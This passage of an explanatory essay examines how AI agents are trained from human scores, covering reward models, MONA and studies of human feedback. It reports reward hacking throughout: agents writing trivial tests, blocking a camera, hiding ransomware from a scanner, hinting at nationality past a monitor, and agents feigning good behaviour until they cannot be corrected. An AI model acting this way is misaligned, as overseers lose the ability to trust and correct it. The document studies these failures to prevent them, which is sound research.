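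Some rewards may never be visible to the agent. Kazemipour and colleagues' agent searches for these rewards and, after enough failed attempts, assumes the worst about any that remain hidden. For example, it gives up a possible treasure chest because the same action might lead to a snake. The algorithm beat the previous best method in 43 of 48 test environments and matched it in the other five. In a clinic at night, an agent this pessimistic would be safe but perhaps not very useful, because it would avoid every reply that nurses never score.

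The algorithm keeps a separate record for each state, so it can't use a score in one state to learn about another. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, replaced the records with a neural network that predicts rewards. They tested it on a simulated robot that earns a point for watering a dry plant and loses one for watering a wet plant. In one experiment, the robot saw its rewards only in the left half of a room, but it learned to water plants in the right half almost as well. The earlier theory classes this problem as unsolvable because the robot's data can't rule out different rewards in the right half.

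The researchers then put cacti in the right half, where the robot never saw the one-point penalty for watering them. It watered them about as often as the other plants, even though they looked different to it. The network had generalised in both experiments, but the robot could not have learned from its scores that only the first generalisation was right.

As a remedy, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models from different random starting points, this time with some cacti in the half where rewards were visible. They repeatedly drew ten models and trained the robot to do well according to the most pessimistic one. This robot watered the most over-watered type of unfamiliar plant about 80% less often than a robot that used a single reward model, and it watered ordinary plants somewhat more. Disagreement between models is a useful sign that the scores leave a case unresolved, but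 it can't reveal a mistake that all the models make.

### Training a model to predict the scores

A network trained to predict rewards, called a reward model, can supply one for every action, so the agent never has to wait for a person. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made this work for complex tasks. Three processes ran side by side. The agent acted and trained on the reward model's predictions. The system picked pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and asked a person which clip was better. The reward model adjusted its predictions to fit all the answers so far.

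To learn from comparisons, the model treats each answer as evidence about two totals. If R₁ and R₂ are the predicted rewards summed over the two clips, the chance that the person prefers the first is

P = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

If two clips have equal total predicted rewards, the person is predicted to choose each with a probability of 50%. If one clip's total is higher by 1, the probability of choosing it is 73%. Training adjusts the predicted rewards to make these probabilities fit the person's choices as closely as possible. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because they sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is plainly better.

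On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Results were mixed on seven Atari games with 5,500 comparisons each. The agent matched or beat ordinary training on some of them, but it never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. People took three to five seconds over each comparison, so a task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took people less than an hour to make.

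Christiano and colleagues collected feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and estimate that their method reduces the feedback needed by a factor of about 1,000. So claim 2 is true for these tasks. But the tasks were forgiving, because a person could see in two seconds whether the robot was doing well, and a fall in a simulator harmed nobody.

The researchers also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start and then leaving the reward model unchanged. In the tennis-like game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the rallies went on and on. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

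Christiano's *Efficient feedback*, on Arbital, explains why an agent needs new feedback as it learns. Its behaviour changes as it improves, and the old feedback doesn't cover the new behaviour. A set of labelled photographs, by contrast, can train any number of image classifiers because the photographs stay the same. A system that answers questions might also provoke unusual follow-up questions, leading to conversations that are rare between people. Christiano proposed training an evaluator alongside the system to predict human ratings, and suspected that this would be hard to do well.

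In 2018, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* turned the method into a research programme. Leike and his co-authors propose learning a reward function from interaction with the user, then training an agent to maximise it with reinforcement learning. The reward model learns what the user wants, and the agent learns how to achieve it. For tasks too hard for people to judge unaided, they suggest training other agents to help with the evaluation.

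### Over-optimising a reward model

A reward model predicts how the overseer would judge each action, and the agent looks for actions with high predicted reward. Some of these actions are good, but others score highly only because the prediction is wrong. The agent finds more of these errors as it searches harder.

Suppose the clinic's agent drafts N replies to each letter and sends the one with the highest predicted score. Ordinary replies are worth anything from 0 to 9, with all values equally likely, and the model predicts their worth perfectly. But one draft in 1,000 contains a phrase that the model badly overrates, so that it predicts a 10 for a worthless reply. The averages are then:

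| Drafts per letter | Predicted score of the reply sent | Actual worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| 30 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 9.0 | 8.1 |
| 1,000 | 9.6 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

The predicted score keeps rising as the number of drafts grows, while the actual worth peaks at about 30 drafts and then collapses. The reward model was right about 99.9% of drafts, so it would have looked excellent in a test on random drafts, which rarely include the ones it overrates. Reinforcement learning can also push the agent towards overrated replies, without drafting thousands of them, because each reward for the overrated phrase makes the phrase more likely. DeepSeek used its reward model for only the last 400 steps as a way of stopping before the collapse.

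A reward model that nobody is updating is a fast but flawed reward function, like the clinic's follow-up rule. Its flaws may be harder to find, because a network is harder for an engineer to read than a rule. But it starts closer to what people want than the rule does, because it has learned from judgements about real replies.

If the nurse keeps scoring replies, the clinic can also keep the overseer's ability to react to unforeseen tricks. At 10,000 drafts per letter, almost every reply the agent sends contains the overrated phrase. If she reads one reply in 1,000, she will see the phrase after about 1,000 replies, and the next version of the model can learn from her score. At 100 drafts, about 10% of replies contain the phrase, and it takes about 10,500 replies for her to see it. Heavy exploitation is therefore the easiest to catch. Spam filters, which are also learned classifiers, work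 fairly well against people who try to evade them, and their operators keep retraining them on new spam.

Updating the reward model works only if the nurse recognises the trick and the clinic can tolerate the bad replies sent in the meantime. The low-stakes condition applies to a reward model as well as to a random sample.

### Judges that reason about each case

A conventional reward model reads an answer and returns a number in a single pass. A language model can read the case, write out its reasoning and then give a verdict, which is much closer to what the nurse does. It can consider a detail of this letter that no earlier example contained, and developers can change what it looks for by rewriting its instructions. DeepSeek moved toward this approach by using a language model to compare answers.

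If such a judge costs as much to run as the agent, k is 1, and scoring every action only doubles the cost of training. Scoring each action four times makes training five times as expensive, which may still be affordable. Developers then don't need to leave most actions unscored, and the judge will detect a fault the first time it appears, if it can recognise it.

That condition is demanding. The language models that Zhong and colleagues used to read code caught only 42–65% of the cheating on software repairs. A judge that reasons still only predicts what the overseer would decide, and an agent in training can exploit its mistakes.

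The effect of a judge's mistakes depends partly on how developers turn verdicts into rewards. Suppose an agent can honestly solve 20% of its tasks, and its judge catches 65% of cheating. If an accepted answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, honest work earns 0.20 on average and cheating earns 0.35, so training favours cheating. If the agent instead loses a point whenever the judge catches it cheating, cheating earns 0.35 − 0.65, or −0.30, and training favours honest work. With that penalty, cheating earns less than honest work even if the judge catches only 42% of it, because its average reward is then 0.16.

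The penalty works as long as the agent can't tell which cheats the judge will miss. The 42–65% figures are averages over many kinds of cheating, and training will push the agent towards the kinds the judge misses. No penalty helps against a kind the judge never catches. Only someone else can find that kind, such as a programmer who rereads one verdict in 1,000, and on average the agent will have used it about 1,000 times before she finds it.

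## Can the score of a single action stand for its long-term effects?

Even a judge who spots every cheat scores an action before some of the effects that make it good or bad have happened. The clinic's nurse scores a reply on Monday, and the boy with the fever gets better or worse on Thursday. Claim 3 is that the nurse's score can still account for that outcome.

In Christiano's example, an agent that serves human happiness might do well to advance basic science that will improve cancer treatment decades later. In principle, an agent rewarded for happiness could discover this by trial and error, but Christiano asks readers to imagine training one over a 40-year horizon. If each of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps had to wait 40 years for its rewards, the training would take 416,000 years. Running more copies would give more data per step but wouldn't make any step shorter. Discounting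 would also be a problem. With one decision a day and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward 40 years away counts for less than 10⁻⁶³ of its full value. For it to count for half, γ would have to be about 0.99995.

Christiano therefore thinks that studying long sequences of actions wouldn't help here, and he wants the score to include the forecast. The overseer then has to predict what the action will lead to and judge how good that would be.

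He admits that the overseer's foresight then limits the agent's, so if the overseer is an unaided person, training will only ever produce human-level reasoning about long-term consequences. He hopes to treat reasoning well as a short task that people can score, and then to let the agent reason for longer than a person would.

### Approval

An approval score includes the overseer's forecast of an action's later effects. An instantaneous reward counts only what the action achieves immediately, so the chess player's queen sacrifice earns nothing. An overseer gives the move high approval if they see the checkmate coming, and probably very little if they don't. Approval is therefore an estimate of the action's value, Q, based on the overseer's understanding of the game rather than on playing it out thousands of times.

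In 2014 Christiano described agents built around such scores, which he called approval-directed. At each point, such an agent does whatever its overseer would rate most highly after thinking it over, whereas a goal-directed agent does whatever it expects to bring about some result. Suppose the clinic's agent works out that frightening a patient slightly today will make it easier to persuade her to have a vaccination next month. An agent whose goal is vaccinated patients has a reason to frighten her, but an approval-directed agent does so only if the nurse would rate the frightening letter highly. It can still carry out long plans if each step makes sense to the nurse, because she will approve the steps one at a time.

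### How MONA works

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and tested it at Google DeepMind. The method targets multi-step reward hacking, where an agent gets an undeserved high return through at least two steps that only work together, such as disabling a check and then doing what the check would have caught.

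When an agent picks its action at step i, ordinary reinforcement learning trains it to maximise the return from that step onwards. An early action therefore gets credit for every later reward it makes easier to obtain, so disabling the check pays. Myopic optimisation keeps only the return's first term, the immediate reward rᵢ, which is the same as setting γ to zero. Disabling the check then earns nothing, but neither does any useful preparation. MONA restores the reward for preparation by adding the overseer's forecast:

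rᵢ + Aᵢ

Here Aᵢ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved the prospects for the rest of the task. Farquhar and colleagues use "approval" only for this term, though in their experiments with language models a single score covers both terms. The training procedure changes only slightly. The agent finishes an episode as usual, then the program cuts the record into one-step episodes and trains the agent on each using that step's score.

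The paper's main theorem identifies what the agent has a reason to control, using a causal influence diagram, in which an arrow runs from each thing to whatever it directly affects. An agent has a control incentive on something if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a quantity that training maximises. In ordinary reinforcement learning, paths lead from the current action through every later state to every later reward, so the agent has an incentive to control them all. Under MONA, the agent has an incentive to control the state its action immediately produces, the immediate reward and the approval, but no state or reward after that. It still has a reason to fool the overseer about the present action.

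Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent trained to make money using a computer. The agent discovers that it can send ransomware by email, but a scanner catches the malicious code. Ordinary training might teach it to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, the agent gets no extra reward for compressing the code unless the overseer thinks compression is useful. This holds even if she has never considered that compression could hide code.

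Removing an incentive doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A myopic agent could still take the first step of a hack by accident, or keep bad habits from earlier training. Longer planning usually collects more reward, but there are exceptions. In a small decision problem in the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead happens to choose a route worth 91 in total, while an agent that looks two steps ahead chooses one worth −91.

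Two more results in the paper bear on claim 3. If A is the value of acting optimally from the next state onwards, a MONA agent acts optimally, so a single score can stand for all of an action's later effects. If A is instead the value of handing the task to an expert after this action, the agent does at least as well as the expert. It can do better because it compares all its options by how well the expert would do after each one, whereas an agent that imitated the expert would repeat her mistakes.

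Both results assume the forecasts are right. A nurse who overestimates how well she would handle a complicated case will approve of replies that lead to one. Small errors can also add up. If each approval is within ε of the action's true value, assuming optimal actions afterwards, the agent may pick an action 2ε worse than the best one, and over T steps it can lose up to 2εT. With 50 steps and an error of 0.005, it can lose up to 0.5 on a task worth 1. This is the worst case, and many errors don't change which action looks best.

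### Rigged tests and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) read a short programming problem, wrote ten tests for it and then wrote a program. This imitates tasks where people can't fully check the work and rely on the agent to help specify what counts as success. Another copy of the model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct, but wasn't told to check whether they covered the problem. The reward for the program was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 for each character of code. The score for the tests counted a tenth as much as the program's reward. Both training methods used the same scores. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve.

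After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating heavily. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with the numbers 1 to 5 already in order, and a program that returned its input unchanged. Each test was correct, so the agent lost no reward for the first step. Its program passed them all and earned an extra 0.016 for being eight characters shorter than one that sorted the list. The MONA agent wrote a program that did sort the list. Across ten runs of each method, ordinary training produced higher measured reward, but MONA's programs did better on separate tests that the agents never saw.

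The overseer's preference for thorough tests probably helped. In an interview with David Lindner, who co-wrote the paper, Filan (2025) objected that ten easy tests are all correct, so they should earn full marks under MONA too. Lindner answered that MONA at least puts no pressure on the model to write easy tests. He also thought that the model scoring the tests mildly preferred thorough ones, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team hadn't tried a version that rewarded correctness alone. MONA removed the incentive to cheat, but a vague preference may have been needed for honest tests to score higher. Lindner finds this realistic, because someone who couldn't explain what was wrong with ten identical tests would still find them odd.

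The second setting is a simulated four-by-four grid with a hole in one corner and two boxes that the agent can push. Each box in the hole adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01, for at most 50 steps. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designers want one box in the hole, but the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both into the hole. The intended route would give a reward of 0.90 if it took 10 steps, and the hack would give 1.70 if it took 30. To set the approval, the researchers calculated how good each position would be for an agent that does the job as intended.

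Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final rates from data the MONA team released. The ordinary agent hacked in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9% of episodes. Farquhar and colleagues also started one agent with a policy that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA removed this behaviour.

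That overseer knew the value of every position. When the researchers added random errors to its forecasts, the fully myopic agent did the job less reliably. Letting the agent plan a few steps ahead made up for the errors, and in some settings it performed well without hacking, but when it planned too far ahead it hacked again. Heath replaced the perfect forecasts with simple models that had learned from examples to predict whether behaviour would turn out as intended or as a hack. The best of these agents never hacked, but it did the intended job only 11.9% of the time. An agent that rarely achieves anything has little opportunity to hack, so this result is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath also trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each version once.

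In the third setting, a model summarises a loan application and then decides on the loan from the summary alone. The designers want it to ignore the applicant's nationality, but using nationality earns more reward on the data. Unlike the MONA agent, the ordinary agent learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, and a monitor failed to notice the hints.

### Whether to wait for the results

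Christiano lets the overseer see an action's short-term consequences before scoring it, because any data the training process could use might as well go to the overseer, whereas Farquhar and colleagues want approval not to depend on the action's actual consequences.

They support this with an experiment in the loan setting, where they replaced the forecast with a real result. A frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the summary received the reward for that decision. Although the agent was still optimising a single step, it learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, because this led the frozen model to make the rewarded decision. The agent had no later self to cooperate with, so Christiano's one-action setting does not protect against this.

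The experiment goes further than Christiano's proposal, though, because it used the result itself as the score, while his overseer looks at the result and then decides on a score. She could notice that the decisions follow nationality and give the summary a lower score. Seeing results can also correct an overseer's bad forecast. Farquhar and colleagues mention a proposal by Liang and co-authors to show overseers simulated outcomes, so that they stop rewarding chatbots for answers that only sound good. Farquhar and colleagues would rather deal with flattery by other means than give the agent a reason to influence what the overseer sees.

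Much of the disagreement depends on whether the overseer understands what caused a result. If the nurse learns that a patient recovered and can see which advice helped, her scoring improves. If she raises the score because patients seem content, without knowing why, training rewards anything that makes patients seem content.

The same concern applies when the overseer gets help with the forecast. *MONA three month later*, a follow-up by the same team, rules out asking a highly accurate predictor, such as a prediction market, how things will turn out and then rating the predicted outcome. Traders betting on the loan agent's reward might spot the hidden hint and bet that it would work, and the overseer would pass on a high score without knowing why. This complicates Christiano's hope of raising the limit on foresight by giving the overseer AI assistance. She can still judge the action herself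 if the assistant explains why it is good, but an assistant that supplies only a more accurate number may bring the hack back.

### Scoring the steps of an argument

Researchers had already been scoring intermediate steps, mainly to make language models better at mathematics. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines the two main methods, outcome supervision and process supervision. In outcome supervision, the learner sees every step of an attempt but gets a label only for the result. In process supervision, it also gets a label for each step, valid or invalid. According to *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), Uesato and co-authors compared the two on mathematical problems in 2022, and Lightman and co-authors found in 2023 that scoring every step worked better than scoring the final answer.

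DeepSeek-R1 later did very well with rewards for final answers. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers part of an explanation. In that study, models were trained to judge completed work and rewarded only for the final verdict, but they also became better at finding the first wrong step. To judge an answer in mathematics, a model usually has to check the derivation, so rewarding good verdicts also rewards good checking. On tasks where an agent acts in several steps, the improvement was smaller, at 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points for three models. Agents often fail such tasks by leaving out something they should have done, in which case there is no wrong step to find.

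*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of training for long tasks, also observes that a single reward at the end gives less and noisier information about each step as the number of steps grows. Scoring individual steps has therefore become a central problem again. Human scoring is expensive, and *TRCA* (2026) notes that automatic methods often score a step by continuing the task from it many times and measuring how often the task succeeds. Those scores come from outcomes, so Farquhar and colleagues would not accept them as approval. *Breaking the Long Horizon* (2026) points out that in long pieces of writing it is hard even to define a correct step, because a passage can continue in many good ways.

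Labelling a step valid also differs from approving it. Expanding a bracket correctly is valid even if the proof doesn't need it, whereas approval depends on whether the step will help. According to *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), a scorer who looks only at the latest step can misjudge whether it will help, because earlier evidence may change what the step is worth. For example, a nurse who reads only the last message in a thread might approve penicillin for a patient who mentioned an allergy to it earlier.

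More surprisingly, an overseer's forecasts can be excellent and still fail to restrain the agent, depending on how training uses them. One standard method, potential-based shaping, pays the agent at each step for the change in the forecast. Suppose the overseer in the camera setting forecasts 0.5 at the start. An honest first move raises her forecast to 0.9, and blocking the camera lowers it to 0.3. The forecast counts as zero once the episode is over. Ignoring discounting and the small cost of each step, the two routes earn:

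| Route | Bonus for the first move | Later bonuses | Boxes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | +0.4 | −0.9 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Blocked camera | −0.2 | −0.3 | 2 | 1.5 |

The bonuses add up to −0.5 on both routes, so an agent that maximises the total still blocks the camera. Engineers value such bonuses because they speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. A myopic agent compares only +0.4 with −0.2, so it leaves the camera alone. Farquhar and colleagues likewise argue that under process supervision in general, if training still passes later rewards back to earlier steps, the agent learns a process that looks good and also collects the undeserved outcome.

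### Rewards from experience

The opposing view is that rewards should depend less on people's forecasts and more on measured consequences. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) object to rewards based on "human prejudgement", where an expert judges an action without seeing its consequences. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* connects the essay with Sutton's older argument that methods that learn from data at large scale eventually beat methods built on human intuition.

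Silver and Sutton's main complaint is the limit that Christiano admits, that an agent trained on an expert's opinions can't discover a strategy the expert underrates. They compare this with training an agent on the experts of earlier centuries. A thousand years ago it would have explained physical events in religious terms, and 300 years ago in Newton's. People got past each set of ideas by making predictions and checking them against the world, which an agent that learns only from human opinion can't do. Silver and Sutton also cite AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs by people, generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

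"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes that rewards come from consequences in the world. A health assistant could learn from the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, a language tutor from exam results, and a scientific agent from measurements of carbon dioxide. People can supply such rewards too, by reporting what happened to them. Someone who has eaten a cake knows more about whether it was good than an expert who has read the recipe. The agent would learn over months or years, and could take steps that look useless or even harmful at first.

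No single measurement captures what a user wants, so Silver and Sutton propose a neural network that combines many measurements into a reward suited to the user's goal. The network then changes in response to how satisfied the user is. If an agent making paperclips began to worry people, their concern would change its reward before it did much damage. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents run autonomously for a long time, and that nothing guarantees perfect alignment.

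Silver and Sutton keep a human judge at the top, who judges after the event. That works for cakes and exams, but it doesn't answer Christiano's 40-year example, and Silver and Sutton say that a new drug still needs trials that nobody can complete overnight. A health assistant can't wait to find out whether its user lives to 90, so it uses this month's heart rate. Somebody still has to forecast that this month's heart rate is a good sign of health in old age, though they do so once for all actions instead of separately for each.

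An agent might forecast the long-term effects itself. Silver and Sutton suggest giving it a world model, which predicts the consequences of its actions. It could learn each step in a long causal chain separately, without waiting for the final outcome. Old medical records already contain 40-year outcomes for some treatments, but not for one that the agent has just invented. An overseer who can't check the agent's prediction has to trust it.

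Steven Byrnes, who works on alignment for this kind of agent, agrees that learning from experience will produce very capable systems, but he objects to the rewards. An agent that really maximised a user's fitness readings would want to force the user to exercise forever. In his view, letting feedback choose among a hundred such measurements doesn't help if every combination of them would motivate something terrible. He also doesn't expect correction to keep working, because an agent that plans well will foresee that people may change its reward, and can behave nicely until they are unable to change it. Byrnes argues this from how such agents learn, without having one to test, and the claim that every combination of measurements is dangerous is the weakest part of his argument. But the paperclip example does assume that people notice the problem while they can still do something about it.

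### Move 37

In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, the program AlphaGo played a move, number 37, that looked like a blunder to top players. They understood only after the game that it was brilliant. If Go experts had scored each move as AlphaGo played it, they would probably have given this one a low score, and training would have made it less likely. Claim 3 is therefore false for those overseers and that action. AlphaGo could learn such moves because its reward came from winning.

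Farquhar and colleagues accept this, writing that it would be difficult, if not impossible, for MONA to produce move 37. They respond that everybody could tell the move was good because the rules of Go determine who has won. Suppose the clinic's agent is rewarded for recovery, and starts sending a strange reply after which more patients report being well. The agent may have discovered something about medicine, or it may have discouraged sick patients from reporting. A reward based on the reports reinforces the reply in both cases. A nurse who sees no sense in the reply gives it a low score in both cases, which avoids reinforcing the trick but also fails to reinforce a real discovery.

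Byrnes remarks that Silver and Sutton want agents to use effective strategies people don't understand, while their colleagues at DeepMind describe such strategies as the danger. He thinks both are right, because these strategies make an agent more capable and also less safe. He finds MONA too limiting to lead to the most capable systems, which he expects, with regret, to need long-term goals. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for systems whose mistakes people could no longer detect. They don't recommend it for today's systems, whose hacks people can still mostly find and fix.

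Approval can also fail when nothing surprising happens in the world. Filan raised an objection with Lindner from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who imagines an agent writing a book one paragraph at a time. The overseer reads the first paragraph, imagines the book it will become, and likes it. If that book would be propaganda for AI and she doesn't realise it, she approves the first step of a bad plan, and a myopic agent learns to take it. Earlier in the interview, Lindner had argued that MONA rewards a bad plan only if it looks at least as good to the overseer as an honest one, and that the bad plans an agent is likely to stumble on will mostly look worse. His argument is plausible for ten identical tests but less reassuring for an agent that writes persuasively.

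The overseer's foresight can improve, however. Silver and Sutton note that AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, changed how people play Go, so an expert today would score some moves differently from an expert in 2016. The clinic could likewise test its strange reply by sending it to half of a group of consenting patients, having doctors examine everyone, and showing the nurse the results. If the patients who received the reply were healthier, she could approve of it from then on.

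## Do people's judgements behave like a reward function?

An expert who has learned something from AlphaZero has a good reason to change her scores. Claim 4 is about whether scores stay the same when there is no such reason. A reward function returns the same number whenever the same action occurs in the same state, apart from any random noise. Its numbers can also be added up, and a higher total means the agent has done better. Developers who feed human scores to an algorithm that maximises return assume that the scores have both properties.

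### The same step from three different dogs

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether people give the same action the same score. They asked people recruited online to train a virtual dog to walk across a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. They told each participant that the dog was already bad, alright or good at the task, and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them by a needlessly long route, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. After every step, the participant gave feedback on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels that included scolding, a mild electric shock, praise and treats.

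Every dog walked to the goal three times, following a script. The first two walks matched its reputation, and the third always took the alright route. Everyone therefore saw the same first step on the third walk, but their scores for it differed:

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean score | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
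| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

On average, people praised the step when it came from a dog that used to be bad and punished it otherwise. The scores for that dog differed significantly from those for each of the other dogs, which did not differ significantly from each other. The large standard deviations show that participants with the same dog disagreed a lot.

If the dog's history is part of the state, the scores still formally come from a function, as claim 4 requires. But praising improvement gives an agent that maximises its return a reason to start badly.

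### How praise can teach an agent to walk in circles

Scores can also fail to add up, even when each one is a fair comment on the step it follows. Suppose a corridor has three squares: A, B and a house. A trainer gives the dog 1 for each step towards the house, meaning "well done", and −0.5 for each step back. The episode ends when the dog goes in. With γ = 0.9, a dog that walks straight from A to the house earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. A dog that paces between A and B forever earns

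1 − 0.5γ + γ² − 0.5γ³ + … = (1 − 0.5γ)/(1 − γ²) ≈ 2.9

A dog that maximises its return therefore never goes in. This is a positive reward cycle, in which the dog returns to where it started with more reward than before. It would go in only if later praise were discounted more heavily, with γ below about 0.82. The trainer could also remove the cycle by giving a reward of −1 for a step back, which cancels the praise for the step forward.

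This problem arises when developers collect scores case by case and then train an agent to maximise their sum. Christiano's one-action setup avoids it because there are no later scores to add, and a myopic agent avoids it too.

### Rewards or messages?

*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people mean their feedback as an incentive or as a message about which steps are right. Only people who mean it as an incentive should have a reason to avoid positive reward cycles. Thirty-nine people trained virtual dogs on a grid of nine squares to follow a path to a house and stay out of a garden. Each of 24 dogs made a single move, which the participant scored from −1 (a mild shock) to 1 (treats).

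The researchers then added up each person's scores along a six-step loop that followed the path, cut back through the garden and returned to the start. The total averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 participants. Participants also seemed to understand what a positive total would mean to a dog, since 92% said that a dog would rather have two scoldings and four praises than nothing.

Another 37 people trained a single dog that improved over eight game days. When it walked the loop on the last day, its average total was still +0.67, and 24 people gave it a positive total.

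*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) is a longer follow-up that includes both experiments and adds one in which the dog performed perfectly for seven days before walking the loop. The average total then fell to +0.19, not significantly different from zero, although the 41 participants still rewarded the correct steps along the path. People reduce their rewards only slowly as a learner improves.

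The 2019 paper also had people train software agents that actually learned from the feedback, in three experiments with 180 participants each. Some agents treated a score as evidence about which behaviour the trainer wanted, while others maximised their total score. People easily taught the whole task to the first kind. In the first experiment, the agents that maximised reward learned to stay on the path but often failed to enter the house, because they were collecting rewards along the way. Their trainers saw this but didn't lower those rewards any more than the other trainers did.

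The task was teachable, since simulated trainers that gave a large reward for reaching the house and punished backward steps taught it to every type of agent. Results were similar when participants saw children instead of dogs on the screen. This is strong evidence that people don't naturally design incentives, at least on a small grid. But participants didn't all give feedback in the same way. In the first experiment, 15 of the 39 mostly rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones, while 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction.

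People seem to expect other learners to interpret feedback too. Sarin, Ho and colleagues found that people expect a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a harmful one (*Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, 2021). *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences. The student keeps writing them after graduating, when the praise has stopped, whereas an agent that wrote them only for the praise would eventually stop.

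### Three ways to read a score

A learning algorithm has to assume what a score means. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, survey the main options. The simplest is to treat the trainer's feedback *f* as an immediate reward:

f = R(s, a)

Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, suits this reading. It estimates an action's value by adding the discounted value of the next state to *f*.

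Alternatively, the score may already include the future:

f = Q(s, a)

Here Q is the action's value if the agent behaves as the trainer wants from then on. TAMER, a system by Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, works roughly this way. It fits a function to all the scores so far and picks the action with the highest predicted score, without adding later scores. An agent should treat approval the same way, because approval already includes the overseer's forecast.

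MacGlashan and his co-authors proposed a third reading, in which the trainer compares the action with what the agent usually does:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the average value of the agent's actions in that state under its current policy, and A is the action's advantage. Suppose three replies to a letter have values of 0, 5 and 10. If the clinic's agent almost always sends the worst one, V is about 0 and the middle reply has an advantage of about +5. Once the agent almost always sends the best one, V is about 10 and the middle reply has an advantage of about −5. The best reply's advantage shrinks towards zero as the agent adopts it, so the trainer praises it less, even though she hasn't changed her mind about what is good.

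This explains why people praised the formerly bad dog, but not why they gave −18.3 to an alright dog that took its usual route, which has an advantage of zero. They may have been comparing the dog with the standard they wanted as well as with its past behaviour.

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm called COACH for advantage feedback. After each action, it changes the policy's parameters θ by

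Δθ = α f ∇π(a|s) / π(a|s)

Here α sets the size of the change, π(a|s) is the probability of choosing the action, and ∇π is the direction in parameter space that raises this probability fastest. Positive feedback makes the action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely. Dividing by π corrects for common actions receiving feedback more often.

One of the researchers used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, the robot learned only three. The researchers also constructed a case in which praise made TAMER perform worse. They gave the robot many quick rewards for staying still near a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it a single reward, it drove forward. The single small reward had lowered TAMER's estimate of the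 value of staying still. Under COACH, any positive feedback for staying still would have strengthened that behaviour.

The table shows how each reading can go wrong:

| What the trainer's score means | Suitable algorithm | A bad match |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | Q-learning | TAMER takes what pays now and ignores what follows |
| Value | TAMER | Q-learning adds future benefits that the score already includes |
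| Advantage | COACH | TAMER can mistake fading praise for a lower opinion of the action |

A trainer may not know which kind of score she is giving, so an algorithm that works with several kinds would be useful. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) modified COACH to account for the discount γ, which the original ignores. They proved that their version converges with immediate rewards, with advantages, and with scores of 1 for the right action and 0 for a wrong one. In simulations on a grid, the modified COACH and Q-learning did well with all three kinds of feedback, while TAMER did badly with immediate rewards.

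However, these scores came from formulas, and the proof for right-or-wrong scores assumes they are added up over a task that never ends. The corridor task ends, and with scores of 1 and 0 there, pacing earns about 5.3 while going into the house earns 1.9.

### Preferences that reflect regret

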